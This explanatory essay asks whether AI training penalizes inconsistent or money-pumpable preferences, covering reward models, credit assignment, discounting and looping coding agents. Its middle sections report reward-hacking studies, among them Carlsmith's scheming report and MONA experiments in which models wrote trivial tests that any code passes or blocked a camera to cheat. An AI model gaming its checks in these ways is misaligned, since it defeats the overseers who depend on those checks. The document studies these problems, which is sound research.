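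Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two experiments on this idea. In one, people imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 copies of a book. Those who compared the outcomes expected the number of copies to affect their happiness more than it did for people who considered only one outcome. That result replicated, but FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, the original work's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that such experiments don't settle whether either mode is reliable. AI developers therefore can't remove the conflict from their labels just by discarding the "wrong" kind.

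### Thumbs and comparisons

Developers collect both joint and separate evaluations. A rater who reads two answers and picks the better one makes a joint evaluation, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up under a single answer makes a separate one. Some cases fall in between, such as when a rater scores fifty answers in a row and remembers some of the earlier ones.

Suppose one answer to a medical question covers every important drug interaction but is badly laid out, and another is tidy but leaves out two of them. A user who sees only the tidy answer may miss the omission, which a rater who sees both can notice at once. Users giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would then favour the tidy answer, while raters comparing the two would favour the complete one.

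The dictionary prices make it possible to work out what a loss would do with labels like these. Suppose developers train a model to predict what people would pay, using squared error and equal numbers of labels for each of the four dictionary prices. The model gets the lowest loss by answering $24 and $20 when its prompt describes one dictionary, and $19 and $27 when it describes both. A model that gave each dictionary the same price in both modes would do best with $21.50 and $23.50. Its average loss would be higher by

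(2.5² + 3.5²)/2 = 9.25

so training penalizes the consistent model.

An assistant that bought and sold at the inconsistent prices would lose money. Seeing only the intact dictionary, it would pay up to $24 for it. Seeing both, it would pay up to $8 more to exchange it for the torn one. Then, seeing only the torn one, it would sell it for $20, and could end up with no dictionary and $12 less. These trades don't affect the training loss on the labels, which is already as low as it can be.

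It is less clear how often real ratings of AI answers reverse. The most direct figure comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), in which annotators scored answers individually and in pairs, using the same 1-to-7 scale. As in Hsee's experiments, only the mode changed. The paired scores implied an order inconsistent with the individual scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that annotators attend to different qualities in the two modes. Some of these mismatches may not be reversals, since two answers could both get a 5 alone and then a 6 and a 5 together.

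More recent studies use language models as graders, as developers often do in training in place of human raters. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models grade pairs of answers, then rewrote the less favoured answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The graders changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer alone. In another test, the graders were supposed to assess only whether the answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. When scoring the answers separately, the graders gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time across models. When comparing them directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed it.

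So side-by-side comparison can also give weight to differences that shouldn't count. In Hsee's experiments it drew attention to the amount of ice cream, and here to tone. The lower flip rate doesn't prove that individual scores are more accurate, though, since a grader that gave every answer a 5 would have a flip rate of zero.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which could have been chance, but the models still picked winners when they had to compare the answers. When the scores were almost equal, repeating the comparison often changed the winner. These changes and the 35% show how unstable comparisons are, but not how often comparisons and individual scores favour opposite answers.

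*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) separates comparison from the form of the reply more carefully. Models rated outcomes in separate prompts, one at a time with their earlier ratings visible, or all together in a list. A list might lead a model to spread out its numbers even if it isn't comparing the outcomes. But the relationship between ratings and outcomes also became more linear when models answered one at a time and could see their earlier ratings, so the paper attributes the change to comparison.

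Another problem with human feedback is that some qualities are much easier to see than others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points. The researchers then used what people had rewarded in the opening turn of a conversation to predict which of two answers those people would prefer later. The predictions were right 54.8% of the time, slightly better than chance. Both answers in each later pair came from the same model, so they may have differed very little.

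A user's complaint during a conversation is also feedback on one answer, and it can conflict with a comparison of two answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed more of the problems it raised, but in most settings a model grader that compared the two versions preferred the one made without it. The user and the grader are different judges, so neither reversed a preference, but training a model on both signals would still give it conflicting targets.

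The task can also affect how people rank gambles, since they rank them differently when choosing between them than when setting prices. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that in both tasks, seeing the gambles alone or together changes which ones people favour.

### One score for each answer

Inconsistent human labels don't always produce a model with inconsistent preferences. Developers often train a *reward model* on human judgments and use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model scores each answer separately, with a single number, it can't rank A above B in joint evaluation and B above A in separate evaluation.

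Suppose a fraction w of the dictionary labels come from side-by-side judgments and the rest from separate ones. A model that assigns each dictionary a single price and minimizes squared error will price the intact one at 24 − 5w dollars and the torn one at 20 + 7w dollars, so it ranks the torn one higher when w is greater than one third. The model's ranking is consistent, but it depends on what proportion of each kind of label the developers happened to collect.

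The same thing can happen when all the labels are comparisons. Suppose three raters disagree about three answers to one prompt just as the members of the company board do, so that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The usual reward model for comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each answer a score s and predicts that raters will choose A over B with probability

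P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. No set of scores can predict all three majorities, just as no utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

Let d be the lead of the majority's choice in one pair. The average loss on that pair is

ℓ(d) = −(2/3) log[1/(1 + e^−d)] − (1/3) log[1/(1 + e^d)]

The three leads, s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A, always add up to zero. The curve ℓ(d) bends upwards everywhere, so moving one lead above zero and another equally far below it raises the loss on one pair more than it lowers the loss on the other. The model therefore minimizes the loss by setting all three leads to zero. It then gives every comparison a probability of 0.5, at a loss of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural).

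A model free to learn a separate probability for each pair would predict two thirds every time. Its loss would be

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) ≈ 0.637

The model that keeps the cycle fits better than the Bradley-Terry model by 0.057 nats per comparison. No trader exploits the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss does not favor consistency. The Bradley-Terry model is consistent because its form can represent only consistent preferences, and this restriction makes its fit worse.

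When the majorities are less symmetrical, a Bradley-Terry model can predict the opposite of what most raters prefer. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The best fit scores A about 0.27 above B and B about 0.27 above C, so it predicts that 63% of raters will choose A over C, but only 40% do.

The chatbot is a separate model, so it can be inconsistent even if the reward model is consistent. In the symmetrical case, A, B and C get equal reward, so the chatbot can choose among them in a cycle without losing reward.

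A Bradley-Terry score normally depends on both the prompt and the answer, so the guarantee covers only answers to the same prompt. Suppose A, B and C are holiday plans, and each prompt lists two of them for the chatbot to choose between. The reward model can score "A" above "B" when the prompt lists A and B, and below "C" when it lists A and C. It can then match all three majorities and reach the lower loss of 0.637. A chatbot trained on those scores would get the highest reward by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

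## Episode boundaries and credit assignment

Training may not penalize a conflict between two choices even when both occur in the same episode, because training methods differ in which rewards they attribute to which choices. A method's rule for this is called its *credit assignment*.

A choice's credit is the number that multiplies its term in the update. In the earlier policy-gradient formula, every choice in an episode has the same credit, R(τ), so a loss at the last step counts against the first choice too. Other methods credit a choice only with the rewards that follow it, or only with the next reward. When only the next reward counts, a later loss doesn't affect the credit of the choice that led to it.

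### Two meanings of "episode"

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, usually because they give a reward at the end of it. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after a choice over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training ended in July, no update could have depended on anything that happened in August, so the incentivized episode cannot extend that far.

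Carlsmith warns that what developers call an episode can differ from the period over which training rewards a model for the effects of its calculations, and that the name may give people false comfort about how far ahead training makes a model look. For example, the usual architecture lets a language model reuse its calculations from earlier tokens, so training favours calculations that will help with later ones. Developers who call the prediction of one token an episode might wrongly conclude that training never rewards the model for preparing for later tokens.

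This limit applies to what training penalizes, which may differ from what the model learns. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes could learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. A model could also learn to make consistent trades in short episodes and apply the same habit over a month, although no update would require it to.

A grader who can predict an action's consequences can penalize a loss before it happens. Carlsmith imagines a person who predicts very accurately how many coins an action will eventually produce and immediately rewards the model based on that prediction. He doesn't count this as lengthening the incentivized episode, because the coins haven't yet caused anything, but the update can be the same as if they had. Developers have a practical reason to train this way. Carlsmith points out that a company that wants a model to maximize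 profit over a year can't wait a year for each reward. It can reward actions that look likely to increase profit, though its guesses will be less precise than the real results.

So a grader could penalize the first swap in a money pump even if the other two never happen. But the grader would need to know a good deal about the model, because the first swap leads to a loss only if the model would also accept the next two offers.

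### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

Even when a loss occurs repeatedly during training, the learning algorithm may not respond to it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term *hidden incentive* for a way of scoring better that is available to the learner but has no effect on its behavior. They tested for such incentives with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action.

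| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers treated each round as a separate episode by setting the *discount factor* to zero, so each choice is credited only with the reward from its own round.

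The test is about gains across episodes, and the agent's preferences are consistent. The test resembles a money pump only in that each choice looks like an improvement when the agent makes it, but the series leaves the agent worse off.

Plain policy-gradient training almost never produced cooperation. The update compares the two actions by their current rewards, and defection earns half a point more whatever happened before. Carlsmith was unsure about this, because an agent that has just cooperated gets unusually high rewards, which might reinforce the policy that led to them. But the agent gets the extra point whether it now cooperates or defects, so on average the point pushes the policy towards neither action.

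Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the parameters of the worst-scoring fifth with those of the best-scoring fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent, even though each learner's updates still ignored future rewards.

A third method, Q-learning, also ignored future rewards. It estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This result looks more fragile in the appendix, where 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation in a larger set that included those five. The researchers had given the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always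 learned to defect.

### Why some agents cooperated anyway

One reason is that an outer procedure can select over a longer period than the inner one. *Non-myopia stories* illustrates this with 100 programs that collect stamps. Gradient descent updates each program every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. Giving up a few stamps now for many more in a month would lower a program's score in the current update but could help it survive the next selection. Krueger and colleagues isolated this mechanism by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step.

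But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step. The researchers' explanation is that an agent's present policy is correlated with its past actions. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p in every round. Its expected reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The first term is the point a learner gains if it cooperated in the previous round, and the second is the half point it gives up if it cooperates now. The total rises with p. Each learner could score higher in the current round by defecting, but the highest-scoring learners tend to be cooperative because they probably cooperated in the previous round too.

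The same correlation can mislead Q-learning. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, so the estimate for defecting rises until the agent switches to mostly defecting. Defections then mostly follow other defections and earn −0.5, so the estimate falls again. The agent rarely tries cooperating during this period, so the estimate for cooperating hardly changes. In the runs that ended in cooperation, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the agent kept returning to cooperation.

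Krueger and colleagues mostly removed both effects by rotating learners through copies of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of a learner's cooperation went to whichever learner came next. Some cooperation remained, up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every step. Rotation failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in the users' interests.

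No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later work is in economics and studies two Q-learners playing each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains their cooperation by a similar link between estimates, including the slow change in the estimate for an action they seldom try. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), this cooperation disappears when the agents' rate of random actions exceeds a certain threshold. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes giving the 2020 game to language models but reports no results. It notes that the game was meant to test learning algorithms, and that a trained language model might cooperate simply by imitating people.

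Population-based training is still rare for language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight models in parallel and replaced those that fell well behind on a fixed set of validation tasks. The groups did better than eight independent models on all four benchmarks. But a model's behaviour in training doesn't change the validation tasks, so the selection doesn't reward sacrificing one task to make a later one easier. It also doesn't evaluate separate choices together unless one validation task contains both.

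Training may connect episodes more often in future. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* predicts that several copies of a model will work on shared code during training, and that developers will probably reward each copy for its own part. If one copy chooses a design that makes another copy's task harder, the harm will then occur in training but lower the wrong copy's reward.

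### Discounting and per-step rewards

In methods that give a reward at each step, the credit for a choice at step t is usually

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at that step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. With γ = 1, all later rewards count in full. With γ = 0.9, a loss 20 steps later counts for only about an eighth of its size.

Discounting can make training favour a choice that loses money. Suppose accepting a trade earns one cent now and costs three cents two steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the credit for accepting is 1 − 3γ² cents, which is positive when γ is below about 0.58.

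| Discount factor | Credit for accepting, in cents |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −1.43 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0 | +1 |

Below a discount factor of about 0.58, training makes the bad trade more likely, even though the whole loss happens inside the episode.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) found a similar change in trained models in *Agentic In-Context Learning*. Their tasks asked a model to identify a hidden answer using tools that cost money. The model's choices came closest to those of a perfect planner when the reward depended on the final outcome, and closest to a rule that looks only one step ahead when each step was rewarded for its immediate progress. Raising the discount factor moved the choices from the one-step rule towards the planner, with the switch occurring between 0.5 and 0.7. The contrast between the two kinds of reward also appeared in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.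 All the tasks were small, and the model knew each tool's reliability in advance.

Per-step rewards don't have to make a model short-sighted. Developers can give every situation a value V and reward each step by the change in V. Around the loop from A to C to B and back to A, the rewards add up to

[V(C) − V(A)] + [V(B) − V(C)] + [V(A) − V(B)] = 0

so the loop earns nothing, and any fee makes it a loss. By contrast, a grader who gives one point for each swap that looks like an improvement might pay three points for the same loop. Wu and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on changes in value, plus a small disturbance designed to leave the best choices unchanged. The model still behaved much like the planner, because its credit covered the later steps as well.

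*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, to keep models from learning plans in which an early step makes it easy to cheat later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Under MONA, the tests earned credit only for their quality as the grader judged it, and the reward for the code affected only the code. The model got a lower training score but wrote better programs.

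The experiment concerned a trick that raised reward, but the same cut would also stop training from correcting a pair of choices that lowered it. If the model chose one data format for its tests and the mismatch lowered its reward when it wrote the code, training would penalize only the code.

MONA relies on a grader to provide the missing foresight, as in Carlsmith's example. The grader must judge whether a step looks useful without observing what follows. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the results a frozen copy of a model got by continuing the task, cheating across steps came back. An outcome can therefore affect an earlier choice through the grader even when the discount factor is zero.

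Replacing the grader with a trained model is difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studied a small simulated world in which an agent should push one block into a hole but can earn extra reward by first blocking a camera. In data released with the original experiment, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA and a perfect grader. In a small follow-up, the best learned grader also prevented cheating, but the agent trained with it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect grader.

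### Cutoffs, resets and summaries

Most reinforcement learning of language models on checkable tasks has a simpler structure, which *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes as one prompt, one answer and one reward, with no discounting. The episode ends with the answer, normally when the model produces a special stop token, so the model's own behaviour determines the episode's length, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes.

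Developers often impose a maximum length as well, and its effect depends on how they score unfinished attempts. One method in that survey gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds the limit. This punishes a model severely for repeating a cycle until it exceeds the limit, even if it loses almost nothing each time around. But if developers score the unfinished attempt as it stands, the limit can hide a loss by ending a money pump after its first swap.

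A long task can also exceed the model's context. The software may then delete old material, or the model may write a summary and continue from that. Developers may still use the final reward to train the choices made before and after this reset. If they instead reward each stretch separately, the reset acts as an episode boundary even though the task continues.

Shared credit doesn't restore information that a summary left out. Suppose the summary records that the agent holds B but omits that it gave up A and paid two cents on the way. The model's context then doesn't show that buying A would complete a loop. A loss at the end could still train the model to rank A, B and C the same way in every stretch, or to write summaries that mention past trades.

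Some training preserves a model's history across episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) resets the environment between attempts at a task but keeps the record of every earlier attempt in the model's context. A choice in the first attempt can therefore influence a choice in the third, and an objective that adds up rewards over all the attempts can penalize a conflict between those choices.

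### One score for a whole attempt

Group-relative methods sample several attempts at the same prompt and subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward. They usually assign the difference as credit to every token in that attempt. All of the model's choices within an attempt then share the same credit, however far apart they are, but this doesn't identify which choice lowered the reward.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task worth 1 point. Two fail and score 0, one succeeds and scores 1, and the last succeeds but loses 0.03 points to a money pump, so it scores 0.97. Subtracting the average score of 0.4925 gives the last attempt a credit of +0.4775. The update therefore makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the bad trades. Training can still discourage the money pump, because successful attempts without it get slightly more credit, but this works only on average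 over many samples.

If all four attempts had succeeded and gone through the same loop, their rewards would have been equal and the update would have been zero. A group-relative method therefore can't penalize a habit that appears equally in every attempt.

### How large the signal is

The difference of 0.03 is small compared with the difference between success and failure. If a model succeeds at the task 80% of the time, its reward has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The standard error of an average over n attempts is 0.4/√n. For this to be as small as the loss from the pump,

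n = (0.4/0.03)² ≈ 178

so the pump must occur about 180 times before its cost equals even one standard error. If it occurs in one episode out of 10,000, that takes about 1.8 million episodes.

| Loss per occurrence | Occurrences needed | Episodes needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 178 | 1.8 million |
| 0.10 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 0.30 | 1.8 | 18,000 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such loops occur in the training of a large model. The largest training set that Xu and colleagues used had 161,213 puzzles. At the assumed rate, one attempt at each puzzle would produce about 16 pumps, and the standard error over those 16 would be 0.1, more than three times the loss.

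Training updates the parameters without testing for statistical significance, so from the start the pump's cost pushes them slightly in the right direction on average. But with so few examples, chance differences in which attempts succeed will usually change the model's trading choices more than the cost of the trades does.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) proposes a way of estimating credit that is meant to reduce noise in long tasks. If a method like this cut the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.1, about 11 occurrences would be enough instead of 178.

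A common adjustment can also make a small loss count for much more. The original group-relative method, GRPO, divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy task succeed, but one goes through the three-cent pump. The rewards are then seven 1s and one 0.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The attempt with the pump is 0.026 below the average, so its credit after the division is about −2.6. Its credit would be exactly the same if it had lost 30 cents instead of three.

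## Long agentic tasks: looping, undoing work and switching plans

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. On a long task, it can waste steps by repeating or undoing its work, even when no trader exploits it. But it may do this because it forgot something or was guessing, so the waste may be weak evidence about its preferences.

### Repeated, reversed and abandoned work

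*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. In one attempt, an agent tried and failed 183 times to replace text in a file called utils.py, and stopped only when it reached its cost limit of $2.

Another agent edited a file at step 14, saw its tests fail, and restored the original at step 17. After four steps the file was unchanged, but the agent had learned that the edit didn't work, so restoring the file was probably sensible. The sequence would resemble a money pump if the agent then made the same edit again without a new reason.

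An agent can also switch between plans without finishing any of them. Suppose it has 60 steps and three possible repairs, each of which takes 30 steps. If it spends 20 steps on each, it finishes none, although it had time for two. *SmartSwitch* (2025) describes a similar habit in models that reason at length about mathematics problems. The models often dropped a promising approach before exploring it properly, and did so more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. A hard problem can cause both switching and errors, so this doesn't prove that the switching caused the errors.

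In one of Liu and colleagues' records, an agent edited the code, went back to reading it, reran its test, found the fault was still there and edited again. It eventually repaired the fault, so the changes of direction only added steps.

### How often agents waste steps

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in 2,500 attempts at the same 500 tasks, using the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.

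| Pattern | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Reading one file three times within ten actions, without editing it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Repeating an identical search within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Repeatedly reading a file, making an edit that fails or is later overwritten, and reading the file again | 5.0% | 8.8% |

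Shu and colleagues call the first pattern a search loop, but an agent that reads ten different files also meets the definition. The pattern in the last row is closer to undoing work and is much rarer. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap between successful and failed attempts, since search loops appeared in 34.2% of attempts at easy tasks and 67.6% of attempts at hard ones.

Successful attempts also differed greatly in length. On one task, one agent passed in 10 steps, while another took 49 and failed repeatedly before passing. On the typical task, 7% to 20% of an agent's actions failed or were later overwritten, depending on the model and the software around it.

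Repetition is often a normal part of programming. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) found that strong models alternated between editing and testing, while weaker ones kept listing and reading files without making an edit. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) defines a "backtrack rate" as how often a short pattern of actions recurs two positions later. An agent that strictly alternated between editing and testing would get the highest possible rate, even if every edit improved the code.

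Loops also occur in everyday use. *Wink*, by Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026), used a language model to classify about 42,800 records of coding agents at work and found loops in 5.21% of them. More capable models don't necessarily loop less. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at following instructions than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its loop rate was higher, at 3.59% compared with 2.18%.

The clearest evidence of agents undoing their own work comes from *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five models code that was already clean and asked them ten times in a row to refactor it, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. Most of the improvement in measured code quality came after the first request, but the models kept editing.

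Across 50 small programs, GPT-5.4 added and then removed an average of 13 code elements per program, compared with 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Some of these removals may be renamings, since the measure identifies a code element partly by its name. Deleting something and later putting it back was rarer. GPT-5.4-mini did so 1.32 times per program, and Opus 4.8 did so 0.02 times.

Evolutionary coding agents, which repeatedly modify a program and build on the versions that score well, undo their own changes more often. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry, usually about five rounds before. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Part of that rise is expected, because deleted lines accumulate and give new lines more to match.

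These studies measured finished models, so they don't show how often such losses occur in training. Developers have also released stronger models since. The large drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that rates measured on one model may not apply to the next.

### Variation between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

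error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For a coding task, the target is to pass every test. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. The table compares two models that each pass half their tests on average.

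| Chance of passing each of two tests | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues generally ran each task at least 30 times and found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. When they split attempts at the same coding task by length, error-incoherence was also higher in the longer half, although both halves had similar scores. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this second result, but an early mistake could make an attempt both longer and less predictable.

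Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The other models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.

High error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has cyclic preferences. A model that went round the same loop in every attempt and always failed the same tests would score 0. A model that chose a different design in each attempt could score much higher, even if it never switched designs during an attempt.

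### Finding the cause of a reversal

Random variation can still produce reversals within one attempt. Suppose an agent chooses between two designs ten times, picking at random each time. It will switch 4.5 times on average. If it has a 90% chance of picking the better design each time, it will still switch about 1.6 times on average.

Suppose an agent replaced version X of a function with version Y at step 40 and went back to X at step 90. To find the cause of this reversal, researchers could restart the agent many times from just before step 90 and change one thing about its context.

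| Change to the context at step 89 | Likely cause if the reversal stops |
|---|---|
| Restore the record of why the agent chose Y | Lost memory |
| Supply accurate test results for both versions | A wrong or noisy estimate of progress |
| Remove repeated copies of X but keep the facts about it | A habit of repeating text already in the context |

Researchers would also need to rerun the task with no change, to see how often the reversal happens by chance, and with an irrelevant note of similar length, since any new text might interrupt a habit. If the agent still went back to X after all three changes, its preference might depend on the context. Researchers could check this by changing what the agent had just read. An agent that chose X after reading a style guide and Y after reading a complaint about speed would be weighing the same two qualities differently at different times.

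Plan switching needs one more check, because an agent can choose a good plan and then carry it out badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates planning from execution and argues that models would make mistakes over many steps even with perfect plans. The check would be to give the agent a complete plan and see whether it still fails to finish.

Nanda and colleagues came close to testing for lost memory. Some of their agents kept rereading an unchanged file even though its contents were still in the history. A monitoring system sent them reminders to stop and use what they had already read. Among agents with loops or similar reasoning problems, 94% recovered after one reminder, according to a language model that judged the next 15 steps. When agents needed several reminders, 74% recovered.

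Deleted text can't explain the rereading, because the information was already in the context. But the reminder also told the agents what to do, and some might have recovered without it. In a separate comparison, the system detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks when it only monitored the agents and in 15.1% when it also intervened, a much smaller effect than the recovery rates suggest.

Missing history doesn't explain the refactoring results either, because Jiang and colleagues kept the whole conversation available. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5 and one program, higher reasoning effort led to more undoing. The researchers attribute the edits to the models' tendency to comply with users. If they are right, each new request makes another change look better than leaving the code alone, whatever state the code is in.

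Opus 4.8's replies fit this explanation. On a set of student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. But the researchers found these statements with a keyword search, so some may have referred to only part of the code.

Restoring missing information can even make reversals easier. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two agents with different requirements took turns editing the same code. They often mistook each other's work for a failed attempt at their own task. Access to the edit history was meant to help them preserve that work, but it also made it easier for an agent to restore its own earlier version. The agents resemble Grace's chief executives, who wasted the company's effort because they wanted different things.

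### Planning ahead

A planner that can foresee that a loop will leave it worse off has a reason not to complete it. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *a confusion about preference orderings* that discussions of money pumps often assume an agent will only move to something it prefers. Suppose an agent in state A prefers A to B but likes C most, and can reach C only through B. It should move to B to reach C. A single step to a less preferred state is therefore not a sign of inconsistent preferences.

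The same agent can count its remaining resources as part of each outcome. If it has version X and 60 steps left, changing to Y and back leaves it with X and 58 steps. A planner that values the steps will refuse this round trip unless it expects to learn something from it. Gustafsson's trader could rearrange the offers to exploit an agent that looked ahead, but nobody does that in an ordinary coding task.

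The planner must also predict its own later choices. If it expects Y to be better, it won't foresee going back to X. An agent with noisy estimates could still notice that it switches often, and decide to change versions only when the expected gain outweighs the work required.

Language models don't always plan this way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found that an agent reasoning step by step tends to pick whatever looks best at each step, and so commits early to choices that are hard to recover from. With their planning method, a Llama model with eight billion parameters often did better than GPT-4o with ordinary reasoning. But the researchers used environments with fixed rules and clear signals of progress, where the consequences of an action are much easier to predict than in a large program.

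### Making the reward count the detour

If the reward depends only on the final tests, training doesn't penalize an agent for editing a file, undoing the edit and making it again. The table compares a direct repair with one that includes these extra steps.

| Reward | Direct repair, 20 steps | Repair with detour, 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the tests pass | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if the tests pass, minus 0.001 per step | 0.980 | 0.978 |
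| 1 if the tests pass within 50 steps | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if the tests pass within 21 steps | 1 | 0 |

Tests can also miss unnecessary changes in the finished code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 repairs that had passed their tests and judged 2,717 of the 15,191 changed pieces of code, or 18%, to be unnecessary. A reward based only on the tests would have given all of these repairs the maximum score.

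A step limit penalizes a detour only when the detour pushes the task past the limit. Suppose repairs take from 21 to 60 steps, with every length equally likely, and the limit is 60. A two-step detour makes the repairs that need 59 or 60 steps fail, so the success rate drops from 100% to 95%. With a limit of 62, every repair would still succeed despite the detour.

A penalty for each step or token lowers the reward for every detour, even in attempts that succeed easily. This includes needless switches between options that would otherwise earn the same reward, such as replacing one version of a function with another when both pass the tests. As with the earlier swap fee of 0.01, training can then penalize a single switch before the agent completes a cycle.

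But a per-step penalty that is too high also discourages useful work. Suppose running extra tests takes five steps and raises the chance of a correct repair from 90% to 94%, adding 0.04 to the expected reward. At 0.001 per step, the total penalty is 0.005, so the tests are worthwhile. At 0.01 per step, the total is 0.05, and training would favour skipping them.

Business simulations often include costs in the score from the start. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, but performance often gets worse over a long run. *AutoVend* (2026) describes later versions that last a simulated year or involve competing agents, and notes that such benchmarks judge a business mainly by its financial results. An agent that bought stock it didn't need and then sold it at a loss would score worse without any special penalty. But we couldn't tell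 from the final balance why it lost the money, since forgetting an order can cost as much as changing its mind about one.

There is little direct evidence on how such charges affect inconsistency. In Wu and colleagues' small tasks, where tools cost money, training on the final outcome brought a model's choices close to those of a perfect planner. Jiang and colleagues suggest penalizing excess edits during training and rewarding models for stopping at the right time, but they didn't train a model this way.

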